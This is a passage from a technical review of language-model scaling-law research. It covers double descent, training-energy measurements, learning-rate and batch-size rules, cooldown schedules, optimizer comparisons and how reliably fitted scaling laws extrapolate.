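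The design may be part of the reason. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) did find double descent by epoch in one of three fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent of the labels wrong. The networks had about 4, 9 and 14 million parameters. In the largest, test loss rose from about epoch 100 to epoch 7,000 and then fell until training ended at epoch 100,000. The two smaller networks showed no second descent in a million epochs.

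| Runs | Largest network | Epochs | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTTER, main sweep | 34 million | 3,000 | None |
| BUTTER, 300-epoch sweep | 134 million | 300 | None |
| BUTTER, 30,000-epoch sweep | 262,000 | 30,000 | None |
| BUTTER, label-noise sweep | 17 million | 3,000 | Up to 20% |
| Kubo, network with second descent | 14 million | 100,000 | 30% |

No BUTTER sweep combined a large network, noisy labels and very long training. The 30,000-epoch runs used only small networks, and the largest networks trained for only 300 epochs.

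Comparing epochs alone can be misleading, however, because an epoch on a larger dataset contains more updates. Kubo and colleagues trained on 50,000 images in batches of 512, so the second descent began after roughly 690,000 updates. A 3,000-epoch BUTTER run on MNIST has about 660,000 updates, and the main sweep's learning rate of 0.0001 is ten times Kubo's, so these runs may well have been long enough. On the white-wine task, which has 4,898 examples, 3,000 epochs make only 48,000 updates. Too little training could thus explain the missing second descent on small tasks, but it is a less convincing explanation on MNIST, where the lower noise level and easier images may matter more.

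Label noise seems to be important for double descent in general. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing the wrong labels eliminated double descent by epoch. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the strongest effects with noisy labels, but also found peaks by model size without added noise, for instance on a harder set of photographs with 100 classes. The lack of a clear second descent in BUTTER's noise-free sweeps is therefore unsurprising. Its absence from the label-noise sweep is more informative, but only for noise up to 20 percent and runs of 3,000 epochs.

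### The energy needed to reach a given loss

Few researchers outside NREL appear to have re-analyzed BUTTER, and the clearest reuse of its losses comes from NREL itself. In *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks*, Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues (2024) reran settings from the main sweep on computers with built-in power meters. Their dataset, BUTTER-E, has 63,527 runs covering 30,582 configurations on CPUs and GPUs. The 2024 paper gives the learning rate as 0.001, but the BUTTER paper gives 0.0001 for the main sweep. The difference shouldn't affect the energy per update, but it would matter to anyone who combined losses from the two sets of runs.

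Energy per epoch rose in proportion to the number of training examples but not to the number of parameters. On GPUs, it hardly changed with network size up to about a million parameters, then rose roughly linearly. A million parameters is about what fits in the GPU's cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor. The GPU has to fetch the parameters of larger networks from slower memory, which takes more energy.

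Tripp and colleagues then combined these measurements with BUTTER's loss curves to find the network size that reaches a given test loss with the least energy. Larger networks need somewhat fewer epochs to reach that loss, and below the cache limit they use little extra energy per epoch. The most energy-efficient size was therefore often well above both the smallest size that could reach the target and the size that needed the fewest arithmetic operations. In nearly all cases, it was within a factor of two of a size at which some part of the computation no longer fit in a cache.

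The exact sizes depend on the hardware, and fixed overhead accounts for a large share of the energy used by networks this small. Even so, the measurements show that training compute, C, can be a poor predictor of a small network's energy use, since two sizes with very different numbers of operations may use nearly the same energy per epoch.

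## Sweeps of the training recipe

BUTTER's main trends largely held across its sweeps of batch size and optimizer. Most language-model studies measure their exponents with a single training recipe, but several teams have varied the recipe along with N and D to find out how much of a scaling law comes from scale and how much from the settings.

### How mistuning enters an exponent

Suppose that well-tuned models have a reducible loss of 1.00 nats at 100 million parameters and 0.50 at 1 billion, which gives an exponent of 0.30. A researcher trains both with the same learning rate, which suits the small model but raises the large model's loss to 0.55. The exponent is now 0.26, and halving the reducible loss appears to take a 14-fold increase in size instead of a tenfold one. If the learning rate instead suits the large model and raises the small model's loss to 1.05, the exponent is 0.32. The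 fit cannot reveal either error, because a power law passes exactly through any such pair of points.

Bad settings can leave the exponent unchanged. If they raise every loss by the same amount, the fit adds that amount to the floor E. If they raise every reducible loss by the same percentage, the fit raises the coefficient A by that percentage. The exponent changes only when the effect of bad settings grows or shrinks with scale, as Porian and colleagues found when they tuned the optimizer separately for each model size. Checking for this requires knowing how the best settings change with N and D.

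### Step Law

Li and colleagues, the team behind the Farseer grid, made the largest attempt to measure this. They trained about 3,700 language models on roughly 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million GPU hours. Learning rates ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0078, increasing by factors of √2, and batch sizes ranged from 32,768 to about 4.2 million tokens, increasing by factors of two. They fitted the best settings from 1,912 of these runs, which covered seven model sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and five data budgets from 2 to 100 billion tokens.

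With η for the peak learning rate, M for the batch size in tokens, and N without embeddings, the result, known as Step Law, is

η = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

M = 0.58 × D^0.571

| Parameters | Tokens | Best learning rate | Best batch size, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 billion | 0.0042 | 300,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 0.0008 | 300,000 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.0016 | 1.1 million |

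A model ten times larger needs a learning rate about five times lower, while the best batch size stays the same. Training on ten times as much data doubles the best learning rate and nearly quadruples the best batch size.

Near the best settings, the loss changes little as the settings vary. Li and colleagues left the combination of 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens out of the fit and trained 120 models there with different settings. Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09 percent, or about 0.002 nats, above the best of the 120. Four earlier rules for choosing the learning rate, some of which also set the batch size, gave losses 0.37 to 0.95 percent above that best result. Even the worst of these rules raised the loss by only about 0.02 nats, roughly a quarter of the reduction expected from doubling the model size under the refitted Chinchilla law. But if an error of that size affected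 only the large model in the invented example, it would lower the exponent from 0.30 to 0.28.

Following the rule also gave a loss within 0.5 percent of the best for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and within 0.25 percent when the training text contained more code or had Chinese added.

The best learning rate depends on the rest of the recipe. Li and colleagues lowered the rate to the same tiny final value in every run, whereas many developers lower it to a tenth of its peak. With a final rate set that way, a higher peak also means a higher final rate, which hurts the last part of training, so the best peak appears lower than it does with a fixed final value.

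### Step Law at small scale

Scaling studies often include models well below 60 million parameters, so it matters whether the rule holds there. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, trained 935 models on simple children's stories. Their main fit uses 815 of these runs, with four sizes from 255,000 to 2 million parameters and 8 to 537 million tokens:

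η = 0.0985 × N^−0.508 × D^0.238

M = 0.00036 × D^0.931

Power laws still described the best settings, and the best batch size again didn't depend on model size, but the constants were quite different. Step Law's learning rate was too high in all 25 combinations of N and D, typically by a factor of four. In the first round of experiments, using Step Law's settings raised the loss by a median of 3.6 percent, about 40 times the gap at Step Law's own test point.

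Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. At 59 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, near the low end of Step Law's range, the small-scale formula still gives only half the learning rate that Step Law does. Romanyukov and colleagues also used different text, a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens and a warmup that lasted 5 percent of each run instead of 2,000 updates. They trained one model per setting, so their error bars leave out the variation between random seeds. Their results are good evidence that the best settings change with scale in a regular way, but the exact formula seems specific to their training recipe.

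### Splitting data into updates and batch size

In the Chinchilla law, D stands for all tokens processed, however the developer groups them. A run on 100 billion tokens can make 100,000 updates with batches of a million tokens, or 400,000 updates with batches of 250,000. Larger batches give a less noisy estimate of how to change the weights, but leave fewer updates. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives each effect its own term:

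L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ, with D = M × K

K is the number of updates, and C here is a fitted constant, not compute. For a given D, putting K = D/M into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives the best batch size:

M_best = (βB/(γC))^(1/(β+γ)) × D^(γ/(β+γ))

The best batch size does not depend on model size N, which is consistent with Step Law's measurements. Substituting the best batch size back into the formula gives a law of the Chinchilla form, with a data exponent of βγ/(β+γ).

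Schaipp fitted this formula to two sets of runs, keeping only the best learning rate for each combination of N, M and K. The first set comes from Step Law's dense models, with 246 combinations for fitting and 54 for validation. The second is an unpublished collection from OpenEuroLLM, a European language-model project, with 191 combinations for fitting and 21 for validation. On Step Law's runs, the formula gave a best batch size of 0.67 × D^0.566, almost identical to Step Law's own result.

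Step Law's own method needs a full sweep of batch sizes at every N and D to find each minimum. Fitting the three-term formula also uses the runs whose batches are too large or too small, so it should need fewer runs. To test this, Schaipp randomly kept one, two or three batch sizes per combination of N and D and compared the formula with a power law fitted directly to the best remaining batch sizes.

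| Batch sizes kept | Combinations used | Exponent, three-term formula | Exponent, direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 246 | 0.566 | 0.468 |
| Three | 102 | 0.580 | 0.455 |
| Two | 68 | 0.555 | 0.210 |
| One | 34 | 0.475 | 0.514 |

The formula recovers nearly the same rule using two batch sizes, and so only 28 percent of the combinations. For a trillion tokens, it gives a best batch size of 3.8 million tokens, compared with 4.1 million from Step Law and 0.9 million from the direct fit. This approach reduces only the number of batch sizes to test, since each remaining combination still needs its own learning-rate sweep.

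According to a separate fit to the batch-size sweeps, to waste no more than 5 percent of compute, a developer has to choose a batch size from a range whose largest value is about four times its smallest.

The same three-term formula is much less reliable for choosing model size. Fitted to Step Law's runs, it has a loss floor of practically zero, which can't be right for text. It also implies a data exponent of 0.079, while a Chinchilla law fitted to the runs with the best batch sizes has a data exponent of 0.336 and a floor of 1.26. The best model size grows with compute C as C^0.67 under the Chinchilla law and as C^0.37 under the three-term formula. If compute rose 1,000-fold, the best model would be about 100 times larger under the Chinchilla law but only about 13 times larger under the three-term formula.

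The formula also suggests that using the same batch size for every data budget can change the measured slope as well as the level. The term B/M^β then stays constant, so a fit would count it as part of the floor, and the rest of the data term would fall with exponent γ. With the constants from Step Law's runs, a batch of 524,288 tokens would add 0.79 nats to the apparent floor, and the data exponent would be 0.18 instead of 0.079. These figures are rough because the floor is doubtful, but the direction of both changes follows from the formula.

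### Schedules and mid-run checkpoints

Most language-model studies have used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve to a low value at a planned end. Hoffmann's warning about mid-run losses applies to this schedule because much of the improvement comes only when the rate falls. At a high rate, updates keep overshooting, and the weights move around a region of low loss without settling. Training past the planned end also works poorly, because the rate is by then too low for much progress and raising it again makes the loss jump.

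With a cosine schedule, each data budget needs a separate run from scratch. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) tested a previously proposed alternative that takes less compute. They kept the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it to zero in a short final phase, the cooldown. A developer can save checkpoints during the constant phase and run a separate cooldown from each one. Each cooldown produces a finished model, so one long run gives valid losses for several data budgets.

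For a model with 210 million parameters, a constant learning rate with a cooldown over the last 20 percent of training matched a tuned cosine schedule at several training lengths. The best constant learning rate was about half the best peak rate for cosine. In a longer run of about 20 billion tokens, a cooldown over only the last 5 percent was nearly as good. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the two schedules gave almost the same average benchmark score.

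Hägele and colleagues also trained models with 33 to 360 million parameters to 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter under both schedules, and the final losses again agreed closely. They estimated how much compute a constant rate with cooldowns would have saved in the Chinchilla experiments, assuming each model was trained to 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Four separate runs would process 70 tokens per parameter in total. One constant-rate run of 22.5 tokens per parameter, plus four cooldowns that each cover the last tenth of their training length, would process 29.5. Total compute would fall from 5.59 × 10^23 to 2.36 × 10^23 operations.

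The extra endpoints are not independent, however, because they share the same initial weights and mostly the same sequence of training text. An unlucky initialization affects all of them, so ten endpoints from one run give less information about the random error of a scaling law than ten separate runs would.

Developers have since used the method for larger sweeps. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with four model sizes from 2 to 16 billion total parameters, six learning rates and five cooldown points per curve. For each size and learning rate, the developers fitted loss against D as a power law with a floor. They compared the six fitted curves at a given number of tokens and used a parabola to find the best learning rate. Where the parabola was too flat to show a clear minimum, they left the result out of their learning-rate law. The runs covered up to 480 billion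 tokens, so the best rates at 960 billion come from extrapolated curves.

### Gemstones

In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) tested how much the recommended split of compute depends on choices that scaling studies rarely vary. They used a constant learning rate to train 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, covering 11 widths from 256 to 3,072 and 18 depths from 3 to 80 layers. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens and publicly released more than 4,000 checkpoints.

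Models with such varied shapes need different learning rates. McLeish and colleagues warn that poor rates could "conflate architectural preferences with hyperparameter sensitivity". They set the rate to 5/(width × √depth), after short tests on four extreme shapes showed that the best rates were similar once scaled this way. The rule gives 0.0022 for a network with a width of 256 and 80 layers, and 0.0005 for one with a width of 3,072 and 12 layers. Some very wide models still had sudden jumps in loss and needed small adjustments.

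They also repeated the first 100 billion tokens of training at half the learning rate and, separately, added cooldowns to checkpoints from the first 100 billion tokens. Then they estimated how the best model size grows with compute, using the direct fit and a version of the envelope method that keeps only the models on the lower convex hull of the losses.

| Checkpoints used | Exponent for N, envelope | Exponent for N, direct fit |
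|---|---|---|
| All, main runs | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Above 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| With cooldown | 0.597 | 0.699 |

McLeish and colleagues compare each row with the first, but the second row is a fairer baseline because the two variations cover only about 100 billion tokens. Compared with the second row, halving the learning rate changes the exponent by only 0.014 with the envelope and 0.025 with the direct fit. Cooldown raises the exponent from the envelope by 0.10 and does not change the exponent from the direct fit.

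The choice of checkpoints has a larger effect. With only checkpoints above 120 billion tokens, the envelope exponent rises to 0.80, probably because the best models for those budgets are missing. At 20 tokens per parameter, 120 billion tokens would suit a 6-billion-parameter model, three times the size of the largest in the set. Every model in this subset is too small for its data, so additional compute appears to be better used on larger models. In another test, limiting the fits to five Gemstones and five of Hoffmann's models with similar sizes, shapes and token counts lowered the direct-fit exponent for the Gemstones from 0.70 to 0.63 and raised Hoffmann's from 0.51 to 0.61.

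The two methods give different results even on identical checkpoints. For a 1,000-fold increase in compute, the envelope exponent of 0.458 implies that the model should be 24 times larger, while the direct fit's exponent of 0.697 implies that it should be 123 times larger. The direct fit changes less from row to row, but this consistency doesn't show that it is more accurate, since a formula can be wrong in the same way on every subset.

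The fixed batch size may contribute to the high direct-fit exponent. All the Gemstones used batches of about 4 million tokens. If Step Law applies to them, that is 13 times the best batch size for 10 billion tokens but less than twice the best for 350 billion. Early checkpoints would then have a higher loss than they would with a tuned batch size, which would exaggerate the benefit of more data. The batch size is unlikely to be the main cause, because Schaipp's direct fit to runs with tuned batches also gave 0.67.

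A scaling formula can predict loss accurately even when it misjudges how to split compute between model size and data. McLeish and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to models below 1.8 billion parameters, and its average error in predicting the loss of the larger models late in training was 0.63 percent.

### Separate laws for separate optimizers

AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, and nearly all the laws above describe models trained with it. Newer optimizers are meant to reach the same loss with less data. An obvious way to compare optimizers is to fit a Chinchilla law to each and see which has the larger exponents.

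*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails. The team trained more than 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, using AdamW and four newer optimizers (Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP). They tuned the learning rate at every model size and most other settings on the smallest model. They then refitted each law repeatedly, leaving out a different run each time. For AdamW, the coefficient A was 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612.

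A and α trade off: both can increase together with almost no change in A/N^α over the sizes tested. Near 400 million parameters, raising α by 0.03 requires raising A by about 80 percent to keep the same loss. B and β trade off in the same way. The five separate fits give values of α from 0.34 to 0.49, but these values are of little use for comparing the optimizers.

Volkova and colleagues therefore fitted all five constants to AdamW and gave every other optimizer just two factors:

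L = E + A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β

A ρ_D of 2 means the optimizer gets as much from each token as AdamW gets from two. The factors were fitted separately for two model families trained on different web text.

| Optimizer | ρ_D, OLMo models | ρ_D, LLaMA models | Time factor, OLMo models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 | 1.26 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
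| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 | 1.44 |

The size factor ρ_N stayed between 0.95 and 1.02, so the newer optimizers seem to reduce the data a model needs without increasing its effective size. The last column comes from a version of the law that replaces tokens with training time. Most of the advantage disappears in that version because the newer optimizers take longer per update, although Muon's size factor rises to 1.22. These time factors depend heavily on the hardware and software.

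When Volkova and colleagues fitted the laws only to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, the shared law had less than half the squared error of the separate laws. This is a good reason to use the shared law for forecasts, but it doesn't show that the optimizers have equal exponents, because the shared law assumes they do. On the runs used for fitting, the shared law's error is at least three times that of the separate laws.

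The theory in the same paper predicts that, for a simplified quadratic problem, an accelerated form of gradient descent has a larger exponent for the number of updates than the ordinary form. To reconcile this with their formula, Volkova and colleagues assume that the loss in the simplified problem and the loss of a language model are on different scales.

### Level or slope

A uniform change in the learning rate mainly shifts the level of the curve. When every Gemstone model was trained at half its usual rate, losses rose slightly and the recommended allocation hardly changed. Using the same rate for all model sizes also affects the slope, because mistuning then raises the loss by different amounts along the curve. By Step Law, a rate that is right for 100 million parameters is five times too high for 1 billion. Using one batch size for all data budgets distorts the data curve for the same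 reason. This conclusion doesn't depend on Step Law's exact constants, because the small-scale experiments also found that the best settings change with N and D.

Cooldown clearly lowers the loss, but the evidence is divided on whether it changes the allocation. In Gemstones, it did under one fitting method but not under the other. Porian and colleagues came close to Hoffmann's allocation with a constant learning rate and no cooldown, which suggests that cooldown has little effect on the slope when the other settings suit each model. Weight decay changes the slope when data is repeated, but none of these sweeps tested it on fresh data.

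The optimizer comparisons cover too narrow a range of model sizes to show whether the exponents differ. Over the 30-fold range that Volkova and colleagues covered, a difference of 0.03 in α would change the size term by about 10 percent. For their largest model, that is less than 0.02 nats, about the difference in loss between two random seeds. Detecting it would require repeated runs at each size, or a much wider range of sizes with every optimizer tuned across that range.

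## How far published runs determine the fitted law

Volkova and colleagues forecast the loss of larger models fairly well, but in their separate law for AdamW, the standard deviation of the coefficient A was almost as large as its value. A set of runs can therefore be enough to determine some of a law's predictions but not others. To find out which predictions the runs determine, several teams have refitted losses that others had published, or compared large collections of fitted laws.

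### Two surveys of fitted laws

For the *(Mis)Fitting* survey, Li and colleagues recorded which details 51 scaling papers provide.

| Detail | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A law with fitted numbers | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Measured scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

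Without the losses and the fitting method, nobody can check whether a surprising exponent comes from the models or from the curve fitting. Among the papers that give the number of data points, most used fewer than 50 per law, and the smallest number was four. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters, and most did not meaningfully test their law.

Li and colleagues then refitted the Chinchilla law to three sets of runs: the 245 that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, those of Porian and colleagues, and their own, which used models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. For budgets above 10^22 operations, the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters was below 18 when they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. The fit also depended on where the search for constants started. On the recovered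 Chinchilla runs, a search that started at Hoffmann's published constants ended almost exactly there, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a closer fit. Researchers who start from published constants may therefore appear to confirm them even when other constants fit better.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, measured how accurately fitted laws predict loss. They collected the training histories of 485 published language models from more than 40 families. The models in a family share an architecture and training data and differ only in size and number of training tokens. Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 laws of the Chinchilla form, typically to the smaller models in a family, and predicted the loss of the largest one. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4 percent. Assuming that the largest model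 would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent.

They regard a 4 percent error as close to the useful limit, because losses can differ by up to 3.5 percent between random seeds and because they found no widely adopted change to language models with a reported benefit below 4 percent. But 4 percent of a loss of 2.5 nats is 0.10 nats, as large as the improvement the refitted Chinchilla law predicts from doubling the data from 10 to 20 billion tokens. A planned sweep can do better, since fits to the Farseer grid and SK-Grid often had errors below 1 percent. The 4 percent figure describes forecasts from public model families, some of which contain only a few sizes.

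Using losses from throughout training, not only the final ones, made the forecasts much more accurate. This is compatible with Hoffmann's warning about mid-run losses because the two results concern different levels of precision. A mid-run loss that is slightly too high matters little to a forecast with an error of several percent, but it can lead to the wrong choice between two splits of compute whose losses differ by a fraction of a percent. The earliest checkpoints did make the forecasts worse. For the OPT and Pythia families, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from above 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent.

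Choshen and colleagues recommend using at least five models of different sizes, because one unlucky run can distort a fit to fewer models. For example, adding Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model to the smaller ones made the forecast worse, and cross-validation, which predicts each model's loss from the others, did not reveal the problem.

They also tested whether a new model family needs its own scaling law. They took A and α from the fit of Muennighoff and colleagues and estimated only the other constants from the new family. In the OLMo family, checkpoints with 1 billion parameters predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1 percent. In the OPT family, forecasts of the 175-billion-parameter model's loss were off by 15 percent when based on a 30-billion-parameter model and by 37 percent when based on an 8.7-billion-parameter one.

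Three combinations of the five constants accounted for 99.49 percent of the variation in the constants across all the families. The logarithm of A rose and fell with α, and the logarithm of B with β. Choshen and colleagues suggest that the law may need fewer constants. Another explanation is the trade-off between A and α that Volkova and colleagues found within single fits, in which case the pattern comes from the limited range of the runs.

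### Why isoFLOP parabolas miss the minimum

Even perfect measurements give a wrong law if the fitting method assumes the wrong shape. Czech and colleagues showed this for the parabolas that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their isoFLOP curves. Whenever α and β differ, the lowest point of such a parabola is not at the true best model size.

The reason appears when the Chinchilla law is written in terms of w = ln(N/N_best), the distance from the best size on a logarithmic axis. At fixed compute, the law becomes

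L = E + K × [e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β]

K is the common value of αA/N^α and βB/D^β at the optimum. Close to the minimum, this is approximately

L = constant + K(α + β)w²/2 + K(β² − α²)w³/6

The second term is a parabola with its vertex in the right place. The third term is zero if α equals β. If α is larger, the curve is steeper on the side of the small models. A parabola has two equal sides, so the best-fitting one compensates by moving its vertex toward larger models. For 15 sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis from N_best/s to s × N_best, the vertex moves by about

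0.114 × (α − β) × (ln s)²

in units of ln N. The shift grows with the square of the grid's width on the logarithmic axis. Compute does not appear in the expression, so the shift is the same at every budget. A line through the fitted minimums therefore has the right slope, which is the allocation exponent, but the wrong intercept.

Czech and colleagues simulated noise-free experiments with Hoffmann's exponents, 0.34 and 0.28. The error in the intercept was 0.3 percent on a narrow grid, from half to twice the best size. On a wide grid, from one-sixteenth to 16 times the best size, it was 4.1 percent, which makes the recommended number of tokens 5.1 percent too low. With exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, the error in the recommended number of tokens was larger, at 1.7 percent on the narrow grid and 23 percent on the wide one. Most text models have exponents closer together than these, while some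 models of images, sound or proteins have a gap closer to this size.

Narrow grids are the most sensitive to where they are centered, which researchers have to guess. If every grid is centered at three times the best number of tokens, the fitted minimum shifts toward the center of the grid. The exponent is still correct if the guess is off by the same factor at every compute budget. If the grids start well centered but drift off center as compute grows, the exponent is also wrong, and the error increases the further the law is extrapolated.

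### Refitting the Llama 3 runs

To see how much this matters in practice, Czech and colleagues recovered the isoFLOP losses from a figure in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. Their parabolas gave an exponent of 0.537 for the best number of tokens, the same as Meta's. They then extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, and did the same with a direct fit of the Chinchilla law to the same points. The parabolas gave a best number of tokens about 60 percent higher than the direct fit did.

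A compute budget 6.5 percent smaller, split well between model size and tokens, would have reached the same loss under the law from the direct fit. Czech and colleagues estimate the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. A 60 percent error in the number of tokens wastes so little compute because the loss is nearly flat around the best split.

The difference between α and β can't explain this result, since β/α was about 0.97 in the fitted law. When Czech and colleagues simulated runs from that law on narrow grids that drifted off center by up to a factor of three, fitting parabolas wasted only 0.2 percent of the budget. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from other features of the real runs.

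Quality filtering narrowed the disagreement between the parabolas and the direct fit. One filter removed runs that extended much farther from the minimum on one side of a curve than on the other. Another removed whole budgets where the curve did not clearly bend upward on both sides. After both filters, the two methods recommended nearly the same split for Llama 3. On the Chinchilla runs, extrapolated to 5.8 × 10^23 operations, filtering reduced the waste from 37.9 to 12.5 percent of the budget, so a sizeable disagreement remained.

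All of these percentages compare the parabolas with the direct fit, which assumes the additive law is correct. If model size and data interact, as the grid studies suggest, the direct fit may be biased too. The Llama 3 comparison also extrapolates to nearly 4,000 times the compute of the largest isoFLOP run.

Researchers often prefer to fit parabolas because fitting all five constants directly can give the wrong values, as it did for Hoffmann and colleagues. Czech and colleagues avoid most of this problem by searching over α and β only. With α and β fixed, the law is linear in E, A and B, so least squares gives their best values exactly.

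In one simulation, reducing the search from five constants to two lowered the condition number from 3.5 × 10^11 to 11. The condition number measures how unevenly the data constrain the constants. It is 1 when the data constrain every combination equally well, and very high when some combination can change greatly with almost no effect on the fit.

They also simulated 9,216 noisy experiments with very unequal exponents and drifting grids. The largest error in the model-size exponent was 716 percent with parabolas, 44 percent with Hoffmann's version of the direct fit and 34 percent with the two-constant search. Parabolas have no bias when the exponents are equal and the grids are centered, but even then their estimates had about eight times the variance of the direct fits.

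### When every run uses the same ratio

A good search still cannot recover what the runs do not contain. Many developers train a series of models at one ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter, and fit a law to the results. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyzed what such a series can determine. With D = kN in every run, the Chinchilla law becomes

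L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

Both terms now depend on N alone, and they rise and fall together. If α equals β, they merge:

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs determine only the sum A + B/k^α, and more such runs would not separate A from B. If α = β = 0.35, k = 20 and the sum is 1,000, infinitely many pairs of A and B fit equally well. The table shows three of them, with their predictions for a model with 1 billion parameters.

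| A | B | Reducible loss at 20 tokens per parameter | Reducible loss at 200 | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,997 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 225 |
| 500 | 1,427 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 20 |
| 700 | 856 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.8 |

All three laws make identical loss predictions for models of any size trained at 20 tokens per parameter. Their predictions differ at every other ratio, and so do their estimates of the best ratio. A developer who plans to stay at 20 can therefore use any of them, but the runs can't establish whether 20 is a good choice.

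Real exponents are rarely exactly equal, but a small difference does little to help separate A from B. With Besiroglu's constants, α and β differ by 0.018, so the ratio between the two terms changes by only 5 percent over a 15-fold range of model sizes, and A and B can be separated only by that change. Kricheli and colleagues proved that the condition number for A and B grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the condition number.

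They derived a test that a team can apply before training anything. It compares the spread of k^(−β) across the planned ratios with a threshold:

variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + mean of k^(−2β))²/100

The 100 is the highest condition number they accept for A and B. With β = 0.28 and equal numbers of runs at 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, the variance is 0.0151, which is above the threshold of 0.0123, so the design passes. With runs at 20 and 100 tokens per parameter, the variance is only about half the threshold, so the design fails. But the test is approximate, and an exact calculation for ten particular model sizes gave the second design a condition number of 80, which is within the limit.

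Of 24 published designs, 11 passed and 13 failed. Hoffmann's passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Volkova and colleagues used four ratios, from 30 to 200, and their design failed, which helps explain why their coefficients were so uncertain. Most of the failing designs missed the target by less than a factor of four, so they still constrain the split between A and B, but only weakly.

### Testing varied ratios

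Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections. Their narrow design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. Their varied design crossed ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, which gave ratios from below 1 to about 55. They fitted four kinds of law to each design and used them to predict the losses of the same held-out runs. The varied design had the lower error in 1,460 of 1,500 comparisons (97.3 percent), with a typical error of 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the narrow design. The narrow design had the closer fit on the runs used for fitting, so choosing between the designs by closeness of fit would have favored the one that predicted held-out runs less accurately.

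The 1,500 comparisons are far from independent, because they come from 50 combinations of text, law and epoch, each fitted 30 times to the same losses from different random starting points. The varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50. It had the lower error in 98.7 percent of comparisons on held-out runs outside the narrow design's range of combinations, but in 72.1 percent on held-out runs that continued the narrow design's pattern. On two of the text collections, the designs were nearly tied on runs that continued the pattern. The losses were training losses averaged over the end of each epoch, which may understate test loss for the second and third epochs.

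Results on larger public models were less favorable. Kricheli and colleagues drew subsets of equal size from ten public releases and compared varied with single-pattern designs. The varied designs did better in only 50 percent of the comparisons, and in 47 percent on the five releases whose models had all finished training. None of the subsets from these five releases passed the test at 1 billion parameters and above, so every design compared there had too little spread. The algebra for a single ratio holds at any scale, but it is still unknown how much a wider spread improves forecasts for large models.

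### Different laws that fit equally well

A varied design reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how much the predictions of two laws can differ at large scale when both fit the same small runs about equally well. Statisticians call the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect. Ordinary fitting software hides this effect because it returns a single law without indicating how many others fit about as well.

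Their search method can prove that it has missed nothing. They first rewrite the law so that raising any of its constants raises the predicted loss of every run in the data. Then they consider a box of laws at once, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each constant. The lower limits give the lowest loss that any law in the box can predict for a run, and the upper limits give the highest. Suppose this range is 2.90 to 3.00 for a run with a measured loss of 3.04. Every law in the box is then off by at least 0.04 for that run.

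Combining these unavoidable misses over all the runs gives a minimum fitting error for the box. If this minimum exceeds the error of the best law found so far, the search discards the whole box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation for each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best law by more than a chosen tolerance. A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest loss that any nearly optimal law predicts at a given scale.

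Mlodozeniec and Frei first applied this to ten artificial losses with 2 percent noise, at training budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 operations. They fitted a power law with a floor, which has three constants. Two fits had errors within 1 percent of the smallest possible, yet at 300 times the largest training budget they differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The case was deliberately hard, because the true curve was two joined power laws, chosen so that several laws would fit well.

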